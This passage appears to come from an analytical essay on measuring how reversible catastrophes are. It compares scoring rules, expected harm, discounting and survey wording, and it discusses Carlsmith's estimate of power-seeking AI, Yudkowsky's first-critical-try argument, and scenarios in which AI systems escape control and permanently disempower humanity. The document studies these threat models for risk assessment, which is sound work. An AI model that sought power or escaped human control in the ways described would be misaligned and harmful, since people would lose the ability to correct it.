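Another rule is to use the worst score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which covers tests of AI models for the EU's Code of Practice, scores each test item under several conditions and offers two ways to combine the scores. One setting averages all the scores, and the other keeps only the lowest safety score for each item before averaging across items.

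A third rule puts the measures in a fixed order of priority. The assessor compares failures on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties.

To compare the rules on the collapse and the published weights, the assessor has to put years and dollars on the same scale as percentages. One way is

score = 100 × amount ÷ (amount + threshold)

A failure at the threshold scores 50, and one that people never recover from scores 100. With the original thresholds, the collapse scores 83 for time, 82 for cost, 99 for options and 5 for future value. The published weights score 100, 100, 1 and 2 on the same four measures.

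| Rule | Collapse | Published weights | Ranked as less reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 67 | 51 | Collapse |
| Average, 40% each for time and cost, 10% each for the others | 76 | 80 | Published weights |
| Worst score | 99 | 100 | Published weights |
| Priority to recovery time | 83 | 100 | Published weights |
| Priority to future value | 5 | 2 | Collapse |

Ranking failures by their worst score places a file that has not yet hurt anyone above the death of 99% of humanity. This rule gives the maximum score to any failure with a single unrecoverable loss, so it can't distinguish between the worst cases. Averaging the scores avoids that problem, but the ranking of these two cases reverses when time and cost together receive more than about 74% of the weight. The facts of the two cases don't determine what the weights should be.

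Averaging scores also makes sense only if the distances between them are meaningful. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of incidents on ten dimensions, including physical harm, privacy and democracy. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats those ratings as ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose one incident scores 3 and 3 on two dimensions and another scores 1 and 4. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the designers had labeled the top level 10 instead of 4, the second would average 5.5 and rank above the first, even though the incidents would be the same.

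Some scores combine permanence with other factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company's policy that scores hazards from 1 to 64 with a formula that adds duration to speed of onset. A permanent harm that develops slowly can therefore get the same score as a brief one that begins suddenly. The review also criticizes the company for not explaining how it scores each component.

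### Reporting a profile

An assessor can instead report all four results, along with what they were trying to restore and over what horizon. One failure is clearly less reversible than another if it is at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one. This test still ranks 17 of the 21 possible pairs among the seven cases without combining the scores. The other four pairs are the weights against each of the transformers, the pandemic and the collapse, and the collapse against the regime. Ranking them depends on which loss matters more, and a single number would hide disagreement about that.

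*AURA* (2025), a method for assessing AI agents, includes a measure of how unevenly the scores are spread. Such a measure would help a little, because readers can use it to detect when a low average depends on one or two high scores. They would still have to look at the separate scores to find out which ones.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also separate kinds of loss, describing the state of humanity by biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and people's meaningful influence over their future. They argue that preserving one doesn't make up for permanently losing another. The collapse mainly damages the capacity to sustain a civilisation, while the regime mainly damages people's influence. How much the regime damages that influence depends partly on how it is distributed among people, which Sienicki and Sienicki leave each assessment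 to specify.

They also warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each kind of permanent loss, because the losses can have common causes. If each of the three chances is 90%, multiplying them gives a 73% chance of avoiding all three losses. The true figure could be anywhere from 70%, if the losses never happen together, to 90%, if they always do.

A single grade is reasonable when it serves a single decision. *Can You Undo It?* sorts an AI agent's actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and by default requires confirmation before any action in the top three. Even there, the grade only supplements limits based on severity.

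### What the first critical try depends on

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses failures from engineering and war to illustrate the first-critical-try argument, that people won't survive a mistake with a powerful enough AI to learn from it. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.)

Engineers couldn't reach NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars to repair it, so they had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The mistake was small, but they couldn't correct it because the lander could no longer receive instructions.

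Another example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built before the Second World War. French commanders expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, long enough to move troops there. The Germans got through too quickly, and France fell in 1940. Yudkowsky's point is that France couldn't go back to 1929 and build the line differently.

Recovery time would give the wrong result here. France was free again within about five years, so its defeat would count as reversible under any threshold measured in decades. But the French army never had a chance to defend the country again using what it had learned. France's recovery depended on allies who were still fighting, and after a worldwide AI takeover there would be no outside allies. Recovery cost is no better as a measure, because a small mistake can disable the only means of repair, as happened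 on Viking 1.

The argument turns on whether people keep the ability to notice and correct the next failure. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one participant defines a critical try as one that is likely to prevent further attempts. Another describes the problem in terms of control theory, as a system that goes off course faster than anyone can steer it back. Put as a condition, people can correct a failure only if

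time to notice + time to respond < time until they lose the means to respond

The Viking engineers lost the means of recovery at once. A later probe, the Mars Observer, was most likely lost because fuel vapour collected in its pipes for eleven months, with no sensor to detect it. Loss of control over AI could be just as hard to notice. Stix and colleagues call it a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to say when people lost control.

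The options measure comes closest to this, because the ability to correct a failure is one of the options people keep or lose. The deleted database, the blackout and the pandemic leave that ability largely intact. So do the published weights, since people can't recall the file but can still fix software flaws and develop vaccines. Extinction ends it. Under the comfortable regime, it may remain only with the rulers, so the assessor has to say whose ability counts.

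A plain count of options would still understate some losses. Pointing the antenna was one of many things Viking 1 could do, so losing that ability would barely change the count. An assessor who wants to test the first-critical-try argument should therefore give most of the weight to the few abilities that people need to repair everything else, such as detecting a fault, agreeing on a response and switching a system off.

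Whether people can correct a failure also depends on how many AI systems fail together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), links a critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to kill or disempower all humans. A single AI might have that ability, or several AIs might have it if they coordinate. Several AIs that seek power separately could also disempower people if they did so close enough together in time. People may have regained full control if a second AI escapes six months after the first, but perhaps not if it escapes within days.

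Carlsmith adds that a try can be critical without being especially dangerous. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water won't survive to learn from the mistake if it contains a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. The options measure can show that a failure would be final, but not how likely it is. The likelihood depends partly on whether people learn enough from weaker systems first, which is what most commenters on *Irretrievability* disagree about.

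The best objection to relying on the ability to correct is that a civilisation-scale loss may matter just as much even if people can still correct the next failure. The collapse leaves survivors who could try again after centuries. In the example from Greaves, temporary mass torture can reduce expected value as much as extinction does, yet later generations could correct whatever allowed it. It would be wrong to treat either loss as a useful lesson just because people survived to learn from it.

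The objection seems right about which failures people should try hardest to prevent. But it doesn't change what the first-critical-try argument requires, because that argument is about why the problem is hard to solve. The number of attempts affects that difficulty regardless of how bad each failure is. Someone can accept the argument and still think the collapse is nearly as urgent to prevent as extinction because of its severity.

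Very large losses also tend to damage people's ability to learn from them. If the engineers who understood the AI had died and its records had decayed, the survivors of the collapse would get a second try only in a weak sense. Their descendants might build the same system five centuries later without knowing what it had done.

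## How the choice of measure changes expected harm

An assessor deciding which failures to guard against needs to know how likely each one is as well as how bad it would be. Expected harm combines the two by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its loss and adding up the results:

expected harm = Σ (probability × loss)

The assessor's choice of how to measure loss can change which failure contributes most to total expected harm. The table gives five of the seven cases invented probabilities of happening this century and assumes at most one will happen. It leaves out the deleted database, which is too small to matter here, and the published weights, which would do their harm through one of the other cases.

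| Case | Probability | Loss in dollars | Expected loss in dollars | Share of future value lost | Expected loss of future value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed transformers | 10% | $300 billion | $0.03 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Pandemic | 2% | $50 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.001 | 0.002% |
| Collapse | 1% | $500 trillion | $5 trillion | 0.145 | 0.145% |
| Comfortable regime | 1% | None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
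| Extinction | 0.5% | $550 trillion | $2.75 trillion | 1 | 0.5% |
| Total | | | $8.78 trillion | | About 1.15% |

Measured in dollars, the collapse accounts for 57% of expected harm, extinction for 31% and the pandemic for 11%. The regime contributes nothing because it has no price. Measured in future value, extinction and the regime account for 44% each and the collapse for 13%.

Suppose a government can afford only one programme, which would cut the probability of one of these failures by a tenth. If it measures harm in dollars, it should target the collapse, which would save an expected $500 billion, compared with $275 billion for extinction. If it measures harm in lost future value, extinction and the regime tie as the best targets, and targeting either is worth more than three times as much as targeting the collapse.

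The dollar total is finite only because extinction has a placeholder price and the regime has none. Strictly, the recovery cost of both is infinite, so any chance of either makes the expected cost infinite. The programme would then appear to achieve nothing, because cutting an infinite total by a tenth leaves it infinite. Expected recovery time has the same problem.

Measuring harm by options lost changes the result again. If we use the shares of options lost given in the earlier verdicts (3%, 14%, 99%, 90% and 100%), the collapse accounts for 33% of expected harm, the regime for 30% and extinction for only 17%. The transformers add almost nothing to the other two totals but account for 10% of this one, because their failure is so much more likely.

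The collapse's loss of 0.145 has two parts. There is a 5% chance that industrial society never returns, which the example treats as a complete loss of future value. In the other 95% of outcomes society does return, but the people who rebuild it face an assumed 10% risk of a later catastrophe that the world would otherwise have avoided:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

Without the later risk, the collapse would account for about 5% of expected harm instead of 13%. The collapse is twice as likely as extinction, so it would contribute equally to expected harm if it destroyed half of future value. For it to destroy that much with the later risk still at 10%, the chance of no recovery would have to be 44%.

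### Whether survivors would rebuild

No one has observed a worldwide collapse, so the 5% can't be based on past cases. Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* works through three imagined catastrophes.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
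| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

The collapse case, one of the seven, leaves 80 million people alive, so it falls between the second and third rows. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

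She expects leftover food and goods to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years, long enough to learn to farm and fish. Repopulating the Earth would take only about 100 to 1,000 people. The survivors would also live in scattered groups, so a drought that killed one group would leave others untouched.

To illustrate the last point, she supposes that eight million people survive in groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. With n groups, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99ⁿ.

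| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez finds the last two rows implausible because 100,000 people in one place would be very unlikely to have a 99% chance of all dying.

The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', and she warns that it underestimates the danger if their fates are linked. If there is a 10% chance of something that would kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 10% however many groups there are. Such a link is hard to imagine after a drought or an earthquake, but easier to imagine after an AI catastrophe if the system that caused the collapse is still running.

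Surviving is also easier than rebuilding. In a companion draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considers survivors who have gone back to hunting and gathering. Farming began separately in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so she expects it to begin again wherever the climate allows. The industrial revolution happened only once, so the likelihood of a second one is much harder to estimate.

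Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising, so another society would probably have done it if Britain hadn't. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded them. Rodriguez estimates how long an industrial revolution would take under both views. If half of all re-runs of history would have produced one by now, she estimates that it would usually come between 500 and 30,000 years after the start of farming. If only a tenth would have, she puts the average wait at 90,000 years.

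Survivors would have fewer easily reached natural resources than their ancestors did, but they would have books, engines to take apart and plenty of scrap metal. Rodriguez's upper limit for recovery is 250,000 years, roughly how long our species needed the first time. She guesses that the survivors' advantages would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. Her best guess is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

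She then estimates the odds of recovery from the chance that nothing natural wipes people out while they rebuild. Human species of one kind or another have lasted about 870,000 years in her calculation, which suggests a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000:

chance of lasting n years = e^(−n ÷ 870,000)

This gives 99.99% for 100 years and about 96% for 33,000 years, close to her published range of 97% to 99.99%.

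The range looks too confident as a forecast of recovery. It estimates whether people would survive long enough to rebuild, and assumes that they would rebuild in that time. A population that farmed for 33,000 years without industrializing would count as a success. The calculation also leaves out extinction from human causes. Rodriguez calls the draft outdated and says she now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

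The philosopher William MacAskill is about as optimistic. He puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at "well over 95%", even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people. But his estimate isn't independent of Rodriguez's, because he advised on the project that her research was part of.

A Happier World, a video series that summarised the chapter on collapse in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives some historical evidence on recovery. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. Europe needed two centuries after the Black Death, and the city of Rome needed about 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak. But no collapse in history has killed more than a fifth of the world's people, and Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan. The script presents coal depletion as the main threat to recovery from a worldwide collapse. If people use up the coal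 that is easy to reach, 80 million survivors would find it very hard to industrialise.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, summarised his conclusions in a comment on the script by A Happier World. He thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. He considers it more important which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's.

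Belfield's concern could matter more than the 5%. Suppose the recovered world is worth only 80% as much as the old one would have been. With the same later risk, the loss from the collapse becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.316

This is more than double the original 0.145 and raises the collapse's share of expected harm from 13% to 24%. A recovered world could also be better than the old one, and no one has good evidence either way.

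Simulations can't supply the missing evidence. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, model ten possible civilisations over 1,000 years. Each uses resources until they run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for a fixed period and starts again with some of its resources restored. One authoritarian civilisation, for example, begins with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year. If no disaster comes first, it collapses after 333 years, lies dormant for 40, and restarts with 60 units, enough for another 50 years.

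Across the ten civilisations, the share of time spent technologically active ranges from about 38% to 100%. The results depend most on how fast the civilisations use resources and how much they get back after a collapse. But Blanco and colleagues chose the recovery values to fit each story and say the values aren't based on observation. Every collapse in the model ends by design, even one set off by a random "existential" disaster, so the model can compare the effects of faster and slower recoveries but can't estimate the chance that recovery never comes.

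### Facing the same dangers twice

Even a complete recovery might leave people worse off than before, because they could have to face a danger they had already survived. Suppose humanity builds superintelligent AI, works out how to keep it safe, and then loses most of its technology in a nuclear war. MacAskill argues that the survivors' descendants would have to redevelop AI and solve the safety problem again. He calls this additional danger "Sisyphus risk".

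In his simplest model, p is the chance of an existential catastrophe during the first run through the dangerous period. If people get through, q is the chance of a setback that returns them to the technology of at least a century earlier. They then recover and face the same risk p a second time. Catastrophe can therefore come in the first run, or in the second after a success and a setback:

total risk = p + (1 − p) × q × p

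MacAskill takes p from Ord's estimate that existential risk this century is about 1 in 6, or 17%, and assumes q is 10%. The second term is then 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total risk to 18.4%.

Setbacks could also happen more than once. Let E be the total risk at the start of any run. People who suffer a setback are back where they started, so they face E again:

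E = p + (1 − p) × q × E

Solving for E gives

E = p ÷ [1 − (1 − p) × q]

With the same figures, E is 18.5%, so allowing for endless repeats adds little. If q were 50%, it would be 29%.

Under this formula, with p at 17% and q at 10%, reducing p by one percentage point lowers the total risk about six times as much as reducing q by one point. This is because the danger is present in every run, while a setback adds to the total risk only by leading to another run.

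For some hazards, the indirect risk could still be larger than the direct one. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's future this century at about 0.1%. A nuclear war could also set civilisation back after people have survived the arrival of advanced AI, so that they face that risk again. If the chance of such a setback is 5% and the risk the second time is 10%, this adds another 0.5 percentage points, making the total about six times the direct risk.

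The model assumes that the second run is as dangerous as the first. MacAskill doubts that survivors would keep enough knowledge of AI safety to make the second run much easier. Unpowered solid-state drives can start losing data within a few years, and hard drives need specialist work after decades of disuse. Much of the practical knowledge is in the heads of a few researchers, most of whom would probably die in a collapse that killed 90% or more of humanity. MacAskill suggests printing the key findings on durable paper or microfilm, which people can read with simple tools.

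Several readers who commented on his argument were more hopeful. Digital files are easy to copy, so no single drive has to last for centuries if somebody keeps moving the data to new ones. People rebuilding an advanced civilisation would also have strong commercial reasons to study the old one. Another reader pointed out that which knowledge survives may matter more than how much. People who remembered how to build powerful AI but had forgotten how to make it safe could be in more danger than people who had forgotten both.

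A more fundamental objection is that p may reflect people's ignorance rather than chance. If making AI safe is either feasible or not, and people don't know which, one success proves that it is feasible. A second run would then carry no new risk of this kind, just as a coin that has either two heads or two tails will always repeat its first result. MacAskill agreed, and he thinks this makes engineered pandemics relatively more important because they depend more on chance.

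The truth could lie between those extremes. Suppose the risk in each run is equally likely to be 4% or 30%, which averages 17%. Surviving the first run raises the probability of the lower figure to 58%, so the expected risk in the second run falls to 15%. That weakens the argument only slightly. The expected risk would fall much further if the two possibilities were close to 0% and 100%.

The timing of a collapse also matters. A collapse before people develop superintelligent AI delays the first time the world faces that danger but doesn't add a second. The 0.145 in the worked example includes the full 10% later risk, which is right only if the world had already got past that danger or if a damaged world would handle it much worse. If the world would have faced the same 10% anyway, the collapse adds only the 5% chance of no recovery.

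Advanced AI might also make setbacks less likely. One reader noted that robots don't catch viruses or need crops, and a few surviving AI systems could hold nearly all of humanity's expertise. MacAskill replies to a stronger version of this objection, that safe superintelligence would prevent every later disaster. He expects instead that, at least for some decades, rival powers will control different systems and use some of them to develop weapons.

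His argument slightly supports a world with one dominant power, since fewer rivals could start a catastrophic war. In the worked example, that would mean accepting a higher chance of something like the comfortable regime in return for a lower chance of collapse. This trade looks good when harm is measured in dollars, because the regime then counts as no loss. When harm is measured in future value, each percentage point of added risk from the regime would cancel a reduction of about 3.4 points in the risk of collapse. Trying to become the dominant power could also provoke a catastrophic war.

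### When a century counts as for ever

The choice of discount rate can remove most of the difference between a long harm and a permanent one. Discounting counts a future harm for less than the same harm today. If a harm costs h at the end of every year for n years and the rate is r, its present value is

present value = (h ÷ r) × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

A permanent harm has a present value of h ÷ r, so the part in square brackets is the temporary harm as a share of the permanent one.

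| Discount rate | 10 years of harm | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a permanent harm counts for only about 5% more than one that ends after a century. If the harm grows with the economy at 2% a year, the gap is larger, because the first century makes up only 62% of the permanent harm's discounted total.

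Suppose the collapse removes 99% of civilisation's yearly value for 500 years, after which civilisation is certain to recover. At a 3% discount rate, the collapse is about 99% as bad as extinction. With the probabilities from the worked example, it would account for half of the expected harm from the three worst cases, and the regime and extinction would account for a quarter each. Without discounting, and with hundreds of millions of years ahead, the loss of 500 years is negligible compared with extinction.

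Whether 3% is a reasonable rate depends on what the analyst is discounting. A government that invests $100 at 3% will have $103 for repairs next year, so a later bill is easier to pay. People may also be richer by then, so losing a dollar would hurt them less. Neither reason clearly applies to lives or political freedom, which nobody can invest for a return.

Another reason to discount is that the future may never happen, much as Tarsney's nullifying events can end a benefit. But 3% is far too high a rate if this is the only reason, since a yearly extinction risk of 3% would leave humanity only a 5% chance of surviving the century. Ord's 17% risk per century corresponds to about 0.19% per year. At that rate, a harm lasting 100 years has only 17% of the weight of a permanent one.

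An assessor who uses a standard financial discount rate has therefore assumed that permanence hardly matters beyond the first century. That can be acceptable when choosing how many spare transformers to buy. For the regime, though, nearly all the harm counted then falls on people alive now and their grandchildren, and the estimate is close to what it would be if the regime were certain to fall in 2126.

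### One step in Carlsmith's estimate

Estimates of existential risk from AI often multiply several probabilities, one of which usually concerns whether people could recover. Joe Carlsmith's influential report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance that AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It multiplies the probabilities of several steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

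| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
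| The failure scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

Reversibility enters the estimate at the fifth step. The first four steps give a 13.5% chance of a failure that costs more than $1 trillion. In 60% of those cases, the failure doesn't permanently disempower humanity, so the estimate includes an 8% chance of an enormous AI disaster that humanity gets through, which is larger than the 5% that most readers remember.

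Two people who agree on the other steps, including how likely a trillion-dollar failure is, can still reach totals that differ eightfold. An optimist who puts the fifth step at 10% gets a total of 1.3%, and a pessimist who puts it at 80% gets 10%.

The 40% also combines people's ability to stop the AI early with their ability to regain control after it has done great damage, either of which might prevent permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki separate these in their chain of events, where a failure to intervene comes before a failure to preserve or restore what people need. A 60% chance of failing to stop the AI and a 67% chance of failing to recover afterwards give about 40% together, but so do 95% and 42%. Both defences look useful under the first pair, while the second suggests that people should concentrate on recovery.

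They also argue that permanent disempowerment needn't begin with a disaster. A gradual loss of influence might never cause $1 trillion in damage, so Carlsmith's fourth step would exclude it.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his figure had risen to more than 10%. To reach 10% by changing only the fifth step, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78%, but he could have revised several steps at once. Treating the first two steps as certain, with the others unchanged, would raise the total to 9.9%.

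### How surveys word permanence

Answers to surveys about AI risk also depend on what respondents take "permanent" to mean. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The group asked other respondents for the probability that people's inability to control AI causes the same outcome, and their median was 10%. This is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Because wording alone can double the answer, small differences between surveys are weak evidence that experts have changed their minds.

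The phrase "similarly permanent" at least rules out short disasters, but it leaves unclear whether 500 years is long enough and who has to lose power. Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether it covers the comfortable regime, whose rulers keep their power. A permanent industrial collapse doesn't clearly fit either, because poor farmers with no AI ruling them aren't disempowered in the usual sense.

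In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and avoided the word "permanent". Its extinction questions also covered a fall in world population to below 5,000. Judges could settle both questions by counting people, but neither definition includes a bloodless takeover by a permanent dictatorship, and neither depends on whether survivors recover. By Rodriguez's figures, 5,000 survivors would be several times the minimum needed to repopulate the Earth, although she thinks they would probably die out.

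That omission could be large. MacAskill thinks that humans survive in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity. If he is right, a survey about extinction would miss most of the outcomes that people working on AI safety want to prevent. He suggests that even extinction may allow a kind of recovery, because another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. An assessor who counts such successors would put the loss from a pandemic that killed everyone well below 100%.

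The 2026 expert survey by Saeri and colleagues uses the broadest wording, since its top severity level covers large but repairable financial losses as well as lock-in. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three narrower outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. They count a world as recovered if it has enough capacity for a viable future, even if it looks different from today's. They give no probabilities, but a survey could adopt their three categories and add a time limit to each.

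The same forecaster can give very different answers to these surveys without changing her beliefs. Suppose each survey asks about the coming century, and she accepts the worked example's invented probabilities and its assumption that at most one of the failures happens.

| What the survey asks about | Cases she counts | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Extinction | 0.5% |
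| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | Collapse and extinction | 1.5% |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Extinction, and perhaps the regime | 0.5% or 1.5% |
| The top severity level in the survey by Saeri and colleagues | All five | 14.5% |

The pandemic doesn't meet the second definition because it kills exactly 10%. The second and third rows can both give 1.5%, but the second includes the collapse and the third includes the regime. If a treaty made the regime impossible, her answer to the third question would fall by two-thirds, while her answer to the second would stay the same.
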